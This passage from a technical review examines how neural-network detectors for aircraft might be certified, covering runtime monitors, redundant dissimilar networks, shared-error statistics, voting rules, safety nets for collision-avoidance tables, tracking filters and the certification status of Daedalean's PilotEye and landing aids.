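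The image monitor's 19% rejection rate is more worrying. If its limits cut off 1% at each end of each property's distribution, it would reject at most 8% of the training images. The rate may be higher because the new runways look different from the 22 used in training, or because the distributions fit the training data poorly.

(The published figures don't quite agree. Every image shows one runway and the detector's recall was 78.1%, so at least 21.9% of the images must have been wrong.)

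### Results on degraded images

Dario and colleagues then degraded every test image in five ways at three strengths, producing 33,180 images. This did not change the recorded positions and attitudes, so the ODD monitor could not have detected it, and they tested only the other two monitors. Each cell gives percentages of all images for weak, medium and strong degradation.

| Degradation | Wrong without a monitor | Residual hazard, image monitor | Availability cost, image monitor | Residual hazard, network monitor |
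|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 28 / 45 / 61 | 4 / 0.5 / 0 | 57 / 54 / 40 | 22 / 32 / 40 |
| Out-of-focus blur | 25 / 42 / 62 | 17 / 0 / 0 | 27 / 58 / 38 | 19 / 33 / 49 |
| Fog | 24 / 26 / 29 | 15 / 6 / 1 | 31 / 59 / 67 | 19 / 20 / 21 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 27 / 39 / 41 | 22 / 33 / 12 | 14 / 13 / 43 | 22 / 33 / 32 |
| Noise | 32 / 60 / 82 | 0 / 0 / 0 | 68 / 40 / 18 | 28 / 56 / 77 |

The zeros for the image monitor mean that it rejected practically every image. In strong fog it rejected 95% of the images, although the detector was still right on 71%. Dario and colleagues consider this acceptable because such conditions are fairly rare. Rejecting foggy images is correct for a detector approved only for clear weather, but the pilot then loses the landing aid when it would be most welcome.

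Frosted-glass blur shows how a monitor can fail unnoticed. At medium strength, the blur nearly doubled the detector's error rate, yet the image monitor rejected 19% of the images, the same share as with no degradation. The four properties apparently change little under this blur. A developer who had tested only noise and brightness would have thought the monitor excellent.

The network monitor did worst on images with strong noise. The detector was wrong on 82% of these images, and the monitor caught only about 6% of the errors while rejecting almost half of the few correct results. It probably missed so many errors because it checks only the boxes that the detector returns, and the detector returns none when it can't find the runway. A simple rule that rejects any approach image in which the detector finds no runway would probably catch many of these cases.

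Dario and colleagues conclude that the availability achieved so far is too low for safety-critical systems. Their monitors are deliberately simple, so better ones may well exist, but any replacement has to outperform random rejection by a much wider margin.

### The Runway Sign Classifier: one network at level D, two at level C

Redundancy has a longer record in certification. The hypothetical sign reader, with one version that speaks, one that brakes and one that is fully autonomous, shows how developers might use redundancy for neural networks.

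A single network was enough for the voice version at design assurance level D. Dmitriev and colleagues had argued that existing rules allow this. They treat training as part of system engineering and give programmers the finished network as a design to implement. In DO-178C's terms, the network then takes the place of the low-level requirements, which level D does not require, so nobody has to trace it to anything. Level D does require tests that cover the high-level requirements, and developers can write these tests in the usual way.

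They also avoid classing the weights as a "parameter data item", DO-178C's term for a file of settings that changes how software behaves. That classification would require developers to verify all the behaviour that results from the file's contents, which is impossible for millions of weights.

The argument is a fair reading of the standard, but it succeeds because level D requires so little evidence about the design. That exemption doesn't apply at level C, so in *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues added a second network for the version that can brake the aircraft. They argue that two dissimilar channels, each developed to level D, can together support a level C function if a monitor compares them.

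| | First channel | Second channel |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | YOLOv2, single-stage | Faster R-CNN, two-stage |
| Main network | DarkNet-19, 19 layers | ResNet50, 50 layers |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |

Different people developed the two channels. The requirements also call for different hardware and for different people to do the verification.

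The comparison monitor passes on YOLOv2's result if both networks return the same sign category and their boxes have an IoU of at least 0.32. Otherwise it marks the output as invalid. Dmitriev and colleagues chose 0.32 to keep the output available more than 95% of the time on their test images, where the two boxes had an average IoU of 0.66. (They give a standard deviation of 0.54, but values between 0 and 1 with that average can't have one above 0.47.)

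That limit is lenient. For a sign 40 pixels wide, two boxes of the right size can be 20 pixels apart and still pass, so the monitor checks the category but only the approximate position. The limit is also based only on availability, with no calculation of how many wrong results would get through.

Dmitriev and colleagues examined 23 objectives that level C adds. They met 14 directly and covered four more by testing the network instead of the final code. They used the redundant architecture to justify the last five, which include traceability of low-level requirements and structural coverage. This is their own analysis and is not an authority's approval.

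Those five objectives depend on the two networks failing differently. The paper reports how well their boxes agree but not how often both networks miss the same sign. The comparison can't detect a shared miss because two empty results also agree.

When one network misses a sign, the output becomes invalid, and the aircraft presumably doesn't brake. If each network independently missed 5% of signs, 9.75% of signs would produce no confirmed detection, nearly twice as many as with one network. The crew could see that the output was invalid, but the safety monitor would be unavailable when it was needed.

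The required images also cover only signs 10 to 16 metres away. An aircraft taxiing at 20 knots and braking at 2 metres per second squared needs about 26 metres to stop, so this version could prevent an incursion only at low speed.

### How much shared errors matter

Suppose two traffic detectors each miss one aircraft in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same aircraft is

P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A misses)

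If two detectors each miss 1 in 1,000 aircraft and their misses are independent, the pair misses one aircraft in a million. If the detectors share even 5% of their misses, the pair misses at least one in 20,000, which is 50 times as many.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Aircraft missed by both |
|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 20,000 |
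| 50% | 1 in 2,000 |

Adding a third network does not help when all three miss the same aircraft, and there are good reasons to expect this to happen. If all the networks use one camera, they receive the same glare and the same two or three pixels of the aircraft. Developers tend to leave the same rare situations out of every dataset, and separate teams may start from the same public, pre-trained network. Using different programming languages protects against coding mistakes but does not help the networks detect a dark aircraft in front of a dark forest.

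Measuring the overlap takes many misses. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that B shares fewer than 5% of A's misses requires 60 misses by A, none shared by B. If A misses one aircraft in 1,000, the test set must contain about 60,000 aircraft. To support the figure of one in a million for the pair, the developers would need 3,000 unshared misses and so 3 million aircraft, as many as they would need to test the pair directly. Redundancy can improve the system, but it doesn't reduce the amount of testing needed to prove that figure.

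Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, propose two measures of overlap. For each image they list all the objects involved, both real ones and false alarms, and calculate

coverage = 1 − (objects that every detector gets wrong / all objects)

certainty = 1 − (objects that at least one detector gets wrong / all objects)

They then average coverage and certainty over the images. In their example, a picture shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, so coverage is 2/3 and certainty is 1/3. The reliability of the combined result lies between these two values whatever rule combines the detectors, since no vote can recover an object that every detector got wrong.

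Coverage is therefore what a perfect voter would achieve. When one detector returns a box and the other returns nothing, a real voter cannot determine which is right. Nagao and Machida used the measures to choose among combinations of two and three detectors on images from a driving simulator. In aviation, the measures could mislead because an empty image with no false alarm counts as perfect. If 990 of 1,000 images show empty sky and both detectors miss the aircraft in the other ten, coverage is still 99%. Developers should calculate coverage only on images that contain an aircraft, and separately for each distance.

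### Choosing a voting rule

Nagao and Machida describe three common ways to combine boxes that overlap and have the same category. The affirmative rule keeps a box if any detector returns it, the consensus rule if at least half do, and the unanimous rule only if all do. The table applies these rules to three invented detectors. Each detector misses 10% of aircraft and draws a false box at a given place in 1% of images, and all errors are independent.

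| Rule | Aircraft missed | False box reported |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 10% | 1% |
| Affirmative | 0.1% | 3% |
| Consensus | 2.8% | 0.03% |
| Unanimous | 27% | 0.0001% |

The comparison monitor in the sign reader applies the unanimous rule. That suits sign reading, where the worst failure is reporting a sign that isn't there, but it is a bad choice for detecting traffic. The right rule can also change during a single landing. Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications* that the worst error while an aircraft is looking for the runway is to mistake a motorway for it, whereas close to the ground the worst error is to miss an obstacle, and it hardly matters whether the system labels a fire engine correctly.

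### Different sensors and a database

Networks that use different sensors should share fewer errors than networks that share a camera. Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén use this principle in *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies* to design a fictional landing aid called "Smart Eye". In poor visibility, it helps the pilot by finding the approach lights, runway surface and markings that the rules require before the aircraft may descend further. One network would detect lights, mainly with a low-light camera, and the other would detect surfaces and markings, mainly with an infrared camera. Either set is enough for a decision to continue, so the aid still works if the weather prevents one network from detecting its set.

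Their hazard assessment rates finding nothing at the decision height as minor, because the pilot climbs away. It rates losing the lights or markings below 100 feet as hazardous. Matching them to the wrong place on the ground is rated catastrophic, because the pilot has no means of noticing, so the system would need level A and a failure rate below one per billion hours.

To meet that requirement, the Smart Eye compares what the networks detect with a stored database of each runway's lights and markings. In the fault tree, the pilot gets wrong information only if a network error and a database error occur together. Forsberg and colleagues call this extremely unlikely, but the fault tree assumes that a correct database exposes every network error. The database would not expose an error that places one light where a neighbouring light is. The system also calculates the lights' positions from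 the aircraft's position, so a navigation error could shift a whole row by one space.

The check against the runway's known geometry has a similar gap, since it misses any error that is consistent with the aircraft being in a different position. Neither check works for obstacles or traffic, because they aren't in a database. For obstacles, the Smart Eye's designers suggest using three or more diverse networks. They acknowledge that the gain from running two differently trained networks on the same task would be hard to measure except through validation tests. They haven't validated the design.

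### Safety nets for collision-avoidance advice

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026), from the German Aerospace Center, describes a method that removes every error, but for a different kind of task. The network replaces a table that lists the correct collision-avoidance advice, such as "climb" or "turn left", for every combination of a few inputs, such as the other aircraft's range and bearing. For the new ACAS X family of collision-avoidance systems, such a table needs at least 4 GiB of memory, and a current flight management computer has about 0.5 GiB.

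A safety net combines the network with a much smaller table:

1. Train a network on the entire original table.
2. Run it on every entry and compare its advice with the correct advice.
3. Store each entry that it gets wrong, with the correct advice, in the small table.
4. In flight, round the situation to the nearest entry. If the small table contains that entry, use the stored advice. Otherwise use the network's.

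Christensen and colleagues built safety nets for two simplified, open-source systems:

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of all networks | 3.2 MiB | 1.4 MiB |
| Size of the small tables | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |

Both would fit in existing equipment, and on a workstation each answer took less than 60 millionths of a second. A poor network makes the small table larger but doesn't make the answers less correct. Because the developers have checked every entry, they don't need to estimate how the network generalises from a sample. Christensen and colleagues argue that this satisfies EASA's objective for a bound on errors with new inputs (LM-04 in the current concept paper) more strongly than any statistical bound could.

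The guarantee covers only the table's entries. Bearings in the horizontal system are 9° apart, so rounding to the nearest entry can change the other aircraft's bearing by up to 4.5°, whereas the original systems interpolate between entries. An earlier safety net, from 2021, came with a proof of agreement over continuous regions, but only for constant speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. "Correct" here means matching the original table, whose advice needs separate validation.

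The size of the tables could also be a problem. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft's speeds at 200 feet per second. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full operating range would take about 1.2 billion entries for each network. If each network still got 99.65% of them right, its small table would contain about 4.2 million entries.

The method needs a complete, finite list of inputs with the right answer for each. No such list exists for photographs, so the method, like proofs over whole input ranges, suits avoidance software but not a detector. The concept also assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position. If a camera supplied the position instead and got it wrong, the safety net would return the advice for the wrong position.

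### Tracking as a filter

A tracker can suppress boxes that appear only briefly, as well as combine measurements. Forsberg and colleagues include such a "history monitor" in a proposed landing system, and Dario and colleagues classify checks for flickering or suddenly vanishing objects as network monitors.

A simple filter reports an object only if the detector finds it in at least three of five successive images. The table shows the filter's effect, assuming that results in successive images are independent apart from the stated chance.

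| What the camera sees | Chance of a box per image | Chance of at least 3 boxes in 5 images |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft against clear sky | 90% | 99.1% |
| Random false box at one place | 1% | 0.001% |
| Cloud edge that resembles an aircraft | 90% | 99.1% |
| Aircraft low against a forest | 9% | 0.6% |

The filter is very effective against random false boxes but does nothing about the persistent cloud edge. In the hardest case, the aircraft against the forest, it cuts the chance of at least one box around the aircraft in five images from 38% to 0.6%. Developers who add a tracker therefore have to measure missed aircraft after the tracker, because good results from the detector alone are a poor guide to what reaches the pilot.

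A tracker can also fill gaps by predicting where an object should be, which helps when a monitor rejects a few scattered images. If another aircraft at 100 knots begins a turn of 3° per second, a straight-line prediction is only about 5 metres off after a two-second gap. But fog or an unusual landscape can make a monitor reject every image for minutes, and no prediction stays accurate that long. The tracker must then drop the object and alert the crew, since a predicted box on a display looks like a detected one unless the designers mark it differently.

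### Assurance for the monitor itself

A monitor meant to make a network safe needs evidence of its own. That evidence is easiest to produce for ordinary software with explicit rules, because developers can specify and test the limits of an approach cone, the comparison of two boxes or a table lookup under DO-178C. Forsberg and colleagues' landing system likewise includes a check that finds the runway's edges without a neural network.

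Learned monitors bring back the difficulties they were meant to solve. The image monitor's code is simple, but its limits come from the training images, so how suitable they are depends on how well those images represent conditions in service. The network monitor learns from detections that the labels count as correct, so any labelling mistakes carry over to it.

Developers also need statistical evidence that the monitor works. To show with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of the detector's errors, they have to test it on about 300 independent errors, and it must catch them all. If the detector errs on one image in 1,000, they have to label about 300,000 images to find that many errors, and an error that persists over successive frames counts only once. They have to start again after retraining the detector, because the network monitor depends on the detector's internal values,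 which retraining changes.

Radiation can flip a bit in the memory that stores a network's weights or intermediate results. Forsberg and colleagues describe a small network, developed for road-sign recognition, that monitors a large one for the effects of such faults. The monitor is small enough that three copies can be installed to protect it against the same faults, but its developers still have to train it correctly.

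The landing system they propose has three types of camera, a main network, an uncertainty estimator, a hardware-fault detector, a history monitor and the runway-edge check, with a redundant copy in case the whole chain fails. They had built only a small part of it. They conclude that this complexity conflicts with the simplicity safety engineers aim for, and that only the most valuable uses of neural networks would justify it.

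## How close is a neural detector to certification for the cockpit?

The publicly documented system closest to certification is PilotEye, which uses cameras to point out other aircraft to the pilot of a light aeroplane. By June 2025 it had passed two of its four certification audits. Its developers had hoped for approval in 2023 but had not publicly announced a certificate by January 2026. Neural networks have also guided test aircraft towards runways, but little has been published about the results. Systems that steer by themselves are even further from certification.

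### What PilotEye shows the pilot

The US avionics maker Avidyne and the Swiss company Daedalean, EASA's partner in the CoDANN studies, developed PilotEye. Avidyne announced it in July 2021 (Avidyne, 2021). O'Connor, in *Avidyne, Daedalean To Develop AI-Based Avionics Vision Systems*, quotes the sales description, a "never-tired, never-distracted second set of eyes". Daedalean is also working on a helicopter version, Ailumina Vista.

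Cima and colleagues analysed Daedalean's traffic detection system, though the finished product may differ in detail. About once a second, the system outputs a list of the aircraft it is tracking, with each one's category, relative position, size, time to collision and the uncertainty of these values. The traffic display uses different symbols for these aircraft than for those detected by transponder. It can also show a small crop of the camera image, so a pilot who sees a bird can dismiss the alert.

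The system only supplements existing traffic equipment. It is for use in good weather, from an hour after sunrise to an hour before sunset, and it suppresses its output below 300 feet because vehicles and parked aircraft would set off alerts. AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*, an article from the US aircraft owners' association, adds that the system tolerates some dirt, fog and rain on the lens but performs worse as visibility falls.

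Daedalean's claims about range are vague. AIN's *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which relies on the company's account, says the system sees farther than a pilot and can identify an object from a few pixels in one frame, but gives no distance. The camera in the EASA study produces images 4,290 pixels wide. If we assume a 60° lens, a light aeroplane with an 11-metre wingspan would be 5 pixels wide and only about 1 pixel high at about 8 kilometres, which is 79 seconds before a head-on collision if both aircraft are flying at 100 knots. A meaningful range claim would state what share of aircraft the system finds at that distance, separately for sky and ground backgrounds.

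### From single images to tracks

The system turns images into traffic information in five steps:

1. Ordinary software masks any part of the aircraft itself that is in view and cuts the image into tiles of 512 × 512 pixels. Covering the whole image takes at least 54 of them.
2. The network processes each tile separately and returns boxes with confidence scores.
3. A tracker subtracts the aircraft's own movement, so that a turn doesn't look like traffic moving sideways.
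4. A new detection starts a tentative track, which stays hidden until further detections confirm it.
5. If the network misses the object in some frames, the tracker extrapolates its position. If the object doesn't reappear, the tracker deletes the track.

Only the second step uses machine learning. Cima and colleagues deliberately kept temporal processing out of the network, because using conventional software for the other steps makes the safety analysis easier. The system also labels each track point as measured or extrapolated, so a display can show the pilot which positions are predictions. However, confirmation takes time, and at a closing speed of 200 knots, the two aircraft get about 100 metres closer with every second spent waiting for another detection.

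The study treats the network as a sensor, so the tracker needs an estimate of the network's errors. Besides ensembles and networks that output their own uncertainty, Cima and colleagues suggest getting this estimate by comparing successive frames, adding a little noise to the image, or using typical errors from test images.

None of this removes systematic errors. One network in the study, for example, consistently mistook traffic cones for helicopters. The study's remedies are to correct the training data or, failing that, to identify the conditions in which the error occurs and handle them separately.

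Cima and colleagues propose measuring brightness and contrast in separate parts of the image, which the whole-image monitors in the runway experiment did not do. This would partly address the problem of missed aircraft. The system could report that it would be unlikely to detect a dark helicopter in front of a dark hillside, although it could not determine that it had missed one.

They doubt that a monitor can justify a lower assurance level for the network itself. A taxiing aircraft can brake when a monitor reports a fault (although stopping on a runway is not always safe). A monitor that recognised missed traffic would have to be about as good at finding aircraft as the detector. Even a perfect monitor would only report the detector's failures, however frequent, and would not prevent them. They conclude that the network, tracker and image monitor together need a high assurance level, and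 that a separate safety monitor cannot reduce it. The sign reader's designers were more permissive and combined two level D channels to support a level C function.

### The same failure with and without a pilot

Cima and colleagues assessed the hazards twice, once for a system that advises a pilot and once for a fully autonomous aircraft.

| What goes wrong | Advice to a pilot | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|
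| Detection fails and the system reports it, no threat nearby | Minor | Minor |
| The same, with another aircraft on a collision course | Minor | Hazardous |
| Detection fails without warning, no threat nearby | Major | Hazardous |
| The same, with another aircraft on a collision course | Hazardous | Catastrophic |
| Wrong information, recognised as wrong | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong information, not recognised | Major, or hazardous with a threat | Catastrophic |

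The advisory ratings depend on pilots looking out of the window as carefully as before. Pilots may well look less carefully, because the product is sold as a second set of eyes that never tires. If they come to rely on it, an unannounced failure becomes more dangerous than the table indicates.

Daedalean wants level C for both products. A hazardous condition requires level C on the lightest aeroplanes but level B on large ones, and the study covers aircraft up to large helicopters. The public version of the study omits the fault trees and the assignment of levels, so outsiders cannot check how the company would justify level C for all these aircraft.

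The failure rates, at least, can meet the certification limits under some assumptions. Suppose the system fails without warning once in 100,000 flight hours, the limit for a major condition on a large aeroplane, and each failure lasts an hour. If a conflicting aircraft appears once in 100 hours, it will coincide with a failure once in 10 million hours, which is the limit for a hazardous condition.

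But this calculation covers system breakdowns. The list of failure conditions omits a working detector that misses one glider, although the effect on the crew is the same. How the authorities classify such misses may matter more than any other choice in the safety case for an advisory detector. The earlier limit of one late detection in 100,000 encounters applies if they treat every miss as a hazardous failure, but the requirement could be far easier to meet if they accept misses up to an agreed rate as normal performance.

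### The certification record

According to *Robust & Safe*, Daedalean's own roadmap, the application for a supplemental type certificate was submitted in December 2021. This certificate approves a modification to an existing aircraft type. In April 2022 the FAA produced an issue paper for the project and EASA produced the equivalent document, a certification review item, but neither is an approval.

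At that time Daedalean expected level C certification in 2023, both for traffic detection and for landing guidance as a pilot's aid. In May 2023, *The AI co-pilots set to feature on general aviation aircraft first* (Hughes, 2023) reported that Avidyne was still aiming for FAA certification that year, with EASA validating the system at the same time. In June 2025, AIN reported that certification was expected at the end of 2025 and that two of four audits were complete. AOPA reported that the third was to begin that summer.

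The four audits normally cover planning, development, verification and the finished product, in that order. Passing the first two suggests that both authorities found Daedalean's plans and development process workable. It is much weaker evidence that the measured performance is good enough, because the authorities review that mainly in the third audit. When AOPA's article appeared, no safety-critical AI had been certified for civil aviation, so the authorities had no precedent to follow.

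Destinus (2026), a European maker of military drones and cruise missiles, announced on 5 January that it had completed its purchase of Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. It says that civil work, including pilot assistance, will continue, but most of the uses it lists are military, and Daedalean's former chief executive now runs its military programmes. The military focus could slow PilotEye down, or the new owner's money could help to finish it.

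The same press release describes Daedalean's technologies as "certified" in a standard paragraph about the company. It names no certificate, aircraft type or authority, so it is not evidence of an approval. As of October 2026, public information does not establish whether the FAA or EASA has approved either product since then. An entry in either authority's list of supplemental type certificates would confirm an approval.

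### Flight tests of a landing aid

*Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) is the best public account of a neural landing aid in flight. Daedalean wrote the report, and the FAA sponsored the research and published the report with a notice that it isn't FAA policy. One aim was to find out whether a camera could back up satellite navigation when someone jams or falsifies the signal.

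The system has a single forward camera and two neural networks. The first network finds runways and follows them with a tracker. The pilot or a flight plan selects one of these runways. The second network extracts the selected runway's outline from a cropped image, and ordinary software combines the outline with the runway's width and slope from a database to calculate the aircraft's position. A filter smooths successive position estimates. The pilot sees how far the aircraft is above, below or beside the approach path, much as with a radio landing aid.

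The operating limits are fairly generous in angle and strict in almost everything else:

- The aircraft is between 2 and 0.3 nautical miles (3,700 and 560 metres) from the runway, on a path of 2.5° to 8°.
- Visibility is at least 4 kilometres and the sun is more than 5° above the horizon.
- The runway has a hard surface and visible markings, and is in the database.

Below about 100 feet, then, the pilot is on their own again.

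Daedalean demonstrated a prototype in Florida on 31 March 2021, in a Cessna 182 with an Avidyne pilot and seats for two FAA observers. The summary reports two flights and 18 approaches, although the appendix lists 20 plots. Some approaches were ordinary, while others tested the system with steep paths, aggressive manoeuvres and fading light.

On the first approach, the system began guiding the aircraft 1.9 nautical miles out. For most of the way down, its output stayed within 0.3° of the GPS track. That angle corresponds to about 24 metres in height at the start and about 8 metres at 0.3 nautical miles. The researchers had no better reference than the GPS, for which they assumed an error of 10 metres. The test therefore couldn't show how accurate the camera was close to the runway.

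This approach was also an easy case because the team had flown 25 earlier approaches to the same runway to collect training images, more than to any other runway in the test. The four approaches to a runway at Vero Beach that the network had not been trained on are better evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. According to a Daedalean press release carried by AVweb (2022), the system identified both trained and untrained runways, but identifying a runway is a weaker result than measuring a position correctly.

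The sample is small. Even if all 18 approaches had been faultless, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 15% per approach. The tests also used a different system from the one whose safety the report analyses. The prototype flew without its monitor for unfamiliar images, which was unfinished, and with extra monitoring logic that the report does not describe.

Balduzzi and colleagues point out that the pilot can check the calculated position on the display, which draws the runway's edges over the camera image. If the lines fit and the database entry is for the runway in view, the position must be right, whatever the network did to find it. With the wrong database entry, the lines can still fit perfectly, as in the geometric check on runway corners. Vero Beach has two parallel runways, 23 and 32 metres wide. If the pilot had selected the wide one while the network followed the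 narrow one, the software would have overestimated the aircraft's distance and height by about 40%. Daedalean leaves the choice between parallel runways to the pilot or another system, so protection against this error has to come from outside the network.

The report concludes that the system performed well, that the causes of its failures were well understood, and that the W-shaped process can lead to performance guarantees. It claims to provide all the elements for a complete safety assessment, but also states that its own analysis is limited in scope. The claim seems fair as a description of a method, but the report is some way from showing that this landing aid meets a particular limit on failures per flight hour.

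### Other programmes and the pilot's part in them

Airbus has aimed to give the aircraft a larger role. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes work for ATTOL, an Airbus project on autonomous taxiing, take-off and landing with an airliner as the test aircraft. The network finds the runway so that the aircraft can land itself at airports without radio landing aids. Airbus's more recent work on runway corners has much better published measurements, including the failures in fog at Charlotte, but it concerns the accuracy of position estimates and is not a certification project.

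Daedalean and the equipment maker Moog have also tested a system that does more than advise the pilot. It navigated a Bell OH-58 helicopter by features on the ground instead of satellites. According to AIN, the system could also find a landing site, pass its location to the flight management system and have the helicopter land there. The sites carried printed markers similar to QR codes, which are much easier to recognise than a clear patch of field. AIN calls the landings far more accurate than satellite-guided ones but gives no measured error.

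Avionics News (2023) reported that Honeywell had agreed to test automatic take-off, landing and collision avoidance with Daedalean, but the agreement does not show how well these systems perform.

Cameras have helped to land aircraft in research projects for some time. One project, C2Land, tested vision-assisted automatic landing on a Diamond DA42, a light twin-engine aircraft (AIN, 2019). One of its researchers expected the need for such systems to come from automated cargo aircraft and air taxis, which may have no pilot to advise.

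### What direct control would add

A detector that only advises the pilot can be wrong fairly often and still be useful, as long as the pilot keeps looking for traffic. Without a pilot, most of the hazard ratings for traffic detection rise by at least one rank. On a large aeroplane, moving from hazardous to catastrophic makes the limit on failure probability a hundred times stricter and raises the required design assurance level from B to A. One camera feeding one network could also hardly satisfy the rule that no single failure may be catastrophic.

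The approval method also stops at about level C, because EASA's initial limits exclude levels A and B and the draft industry standard goes no higher than C. Daedalean's roadmap nevertheless had landing guidance at level B in 2024, with direct control of the aircraft for emergency landings.

An autonomous aircraft also has to do what the advisory version leaves to the pilot. The landing aid stops giving guidance 0.3 nautical miles from the runway, about 17 seconds away for a light aeroplane at 65 knots. If guidance drops out during an advisory approach, the pilot looks up and lands or climbs away. An autopilot would need another source of guidance to do either, and would have to switch to it smoothly near the ground.

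Emergency landing may still be the most promising first use of direct control, because if the only pilot has collapsed, a system that lands safely nine times out of ten is much better than no system. EASA's suggestion of lowering the assurance level by one step for equipment with a proven safety benefit might help, although it excludes the most catastrophic failure conditions. The developers would also have to show that the system practically never takes over from a healthy pilot, but they could use conventional software to decide when it takes over.
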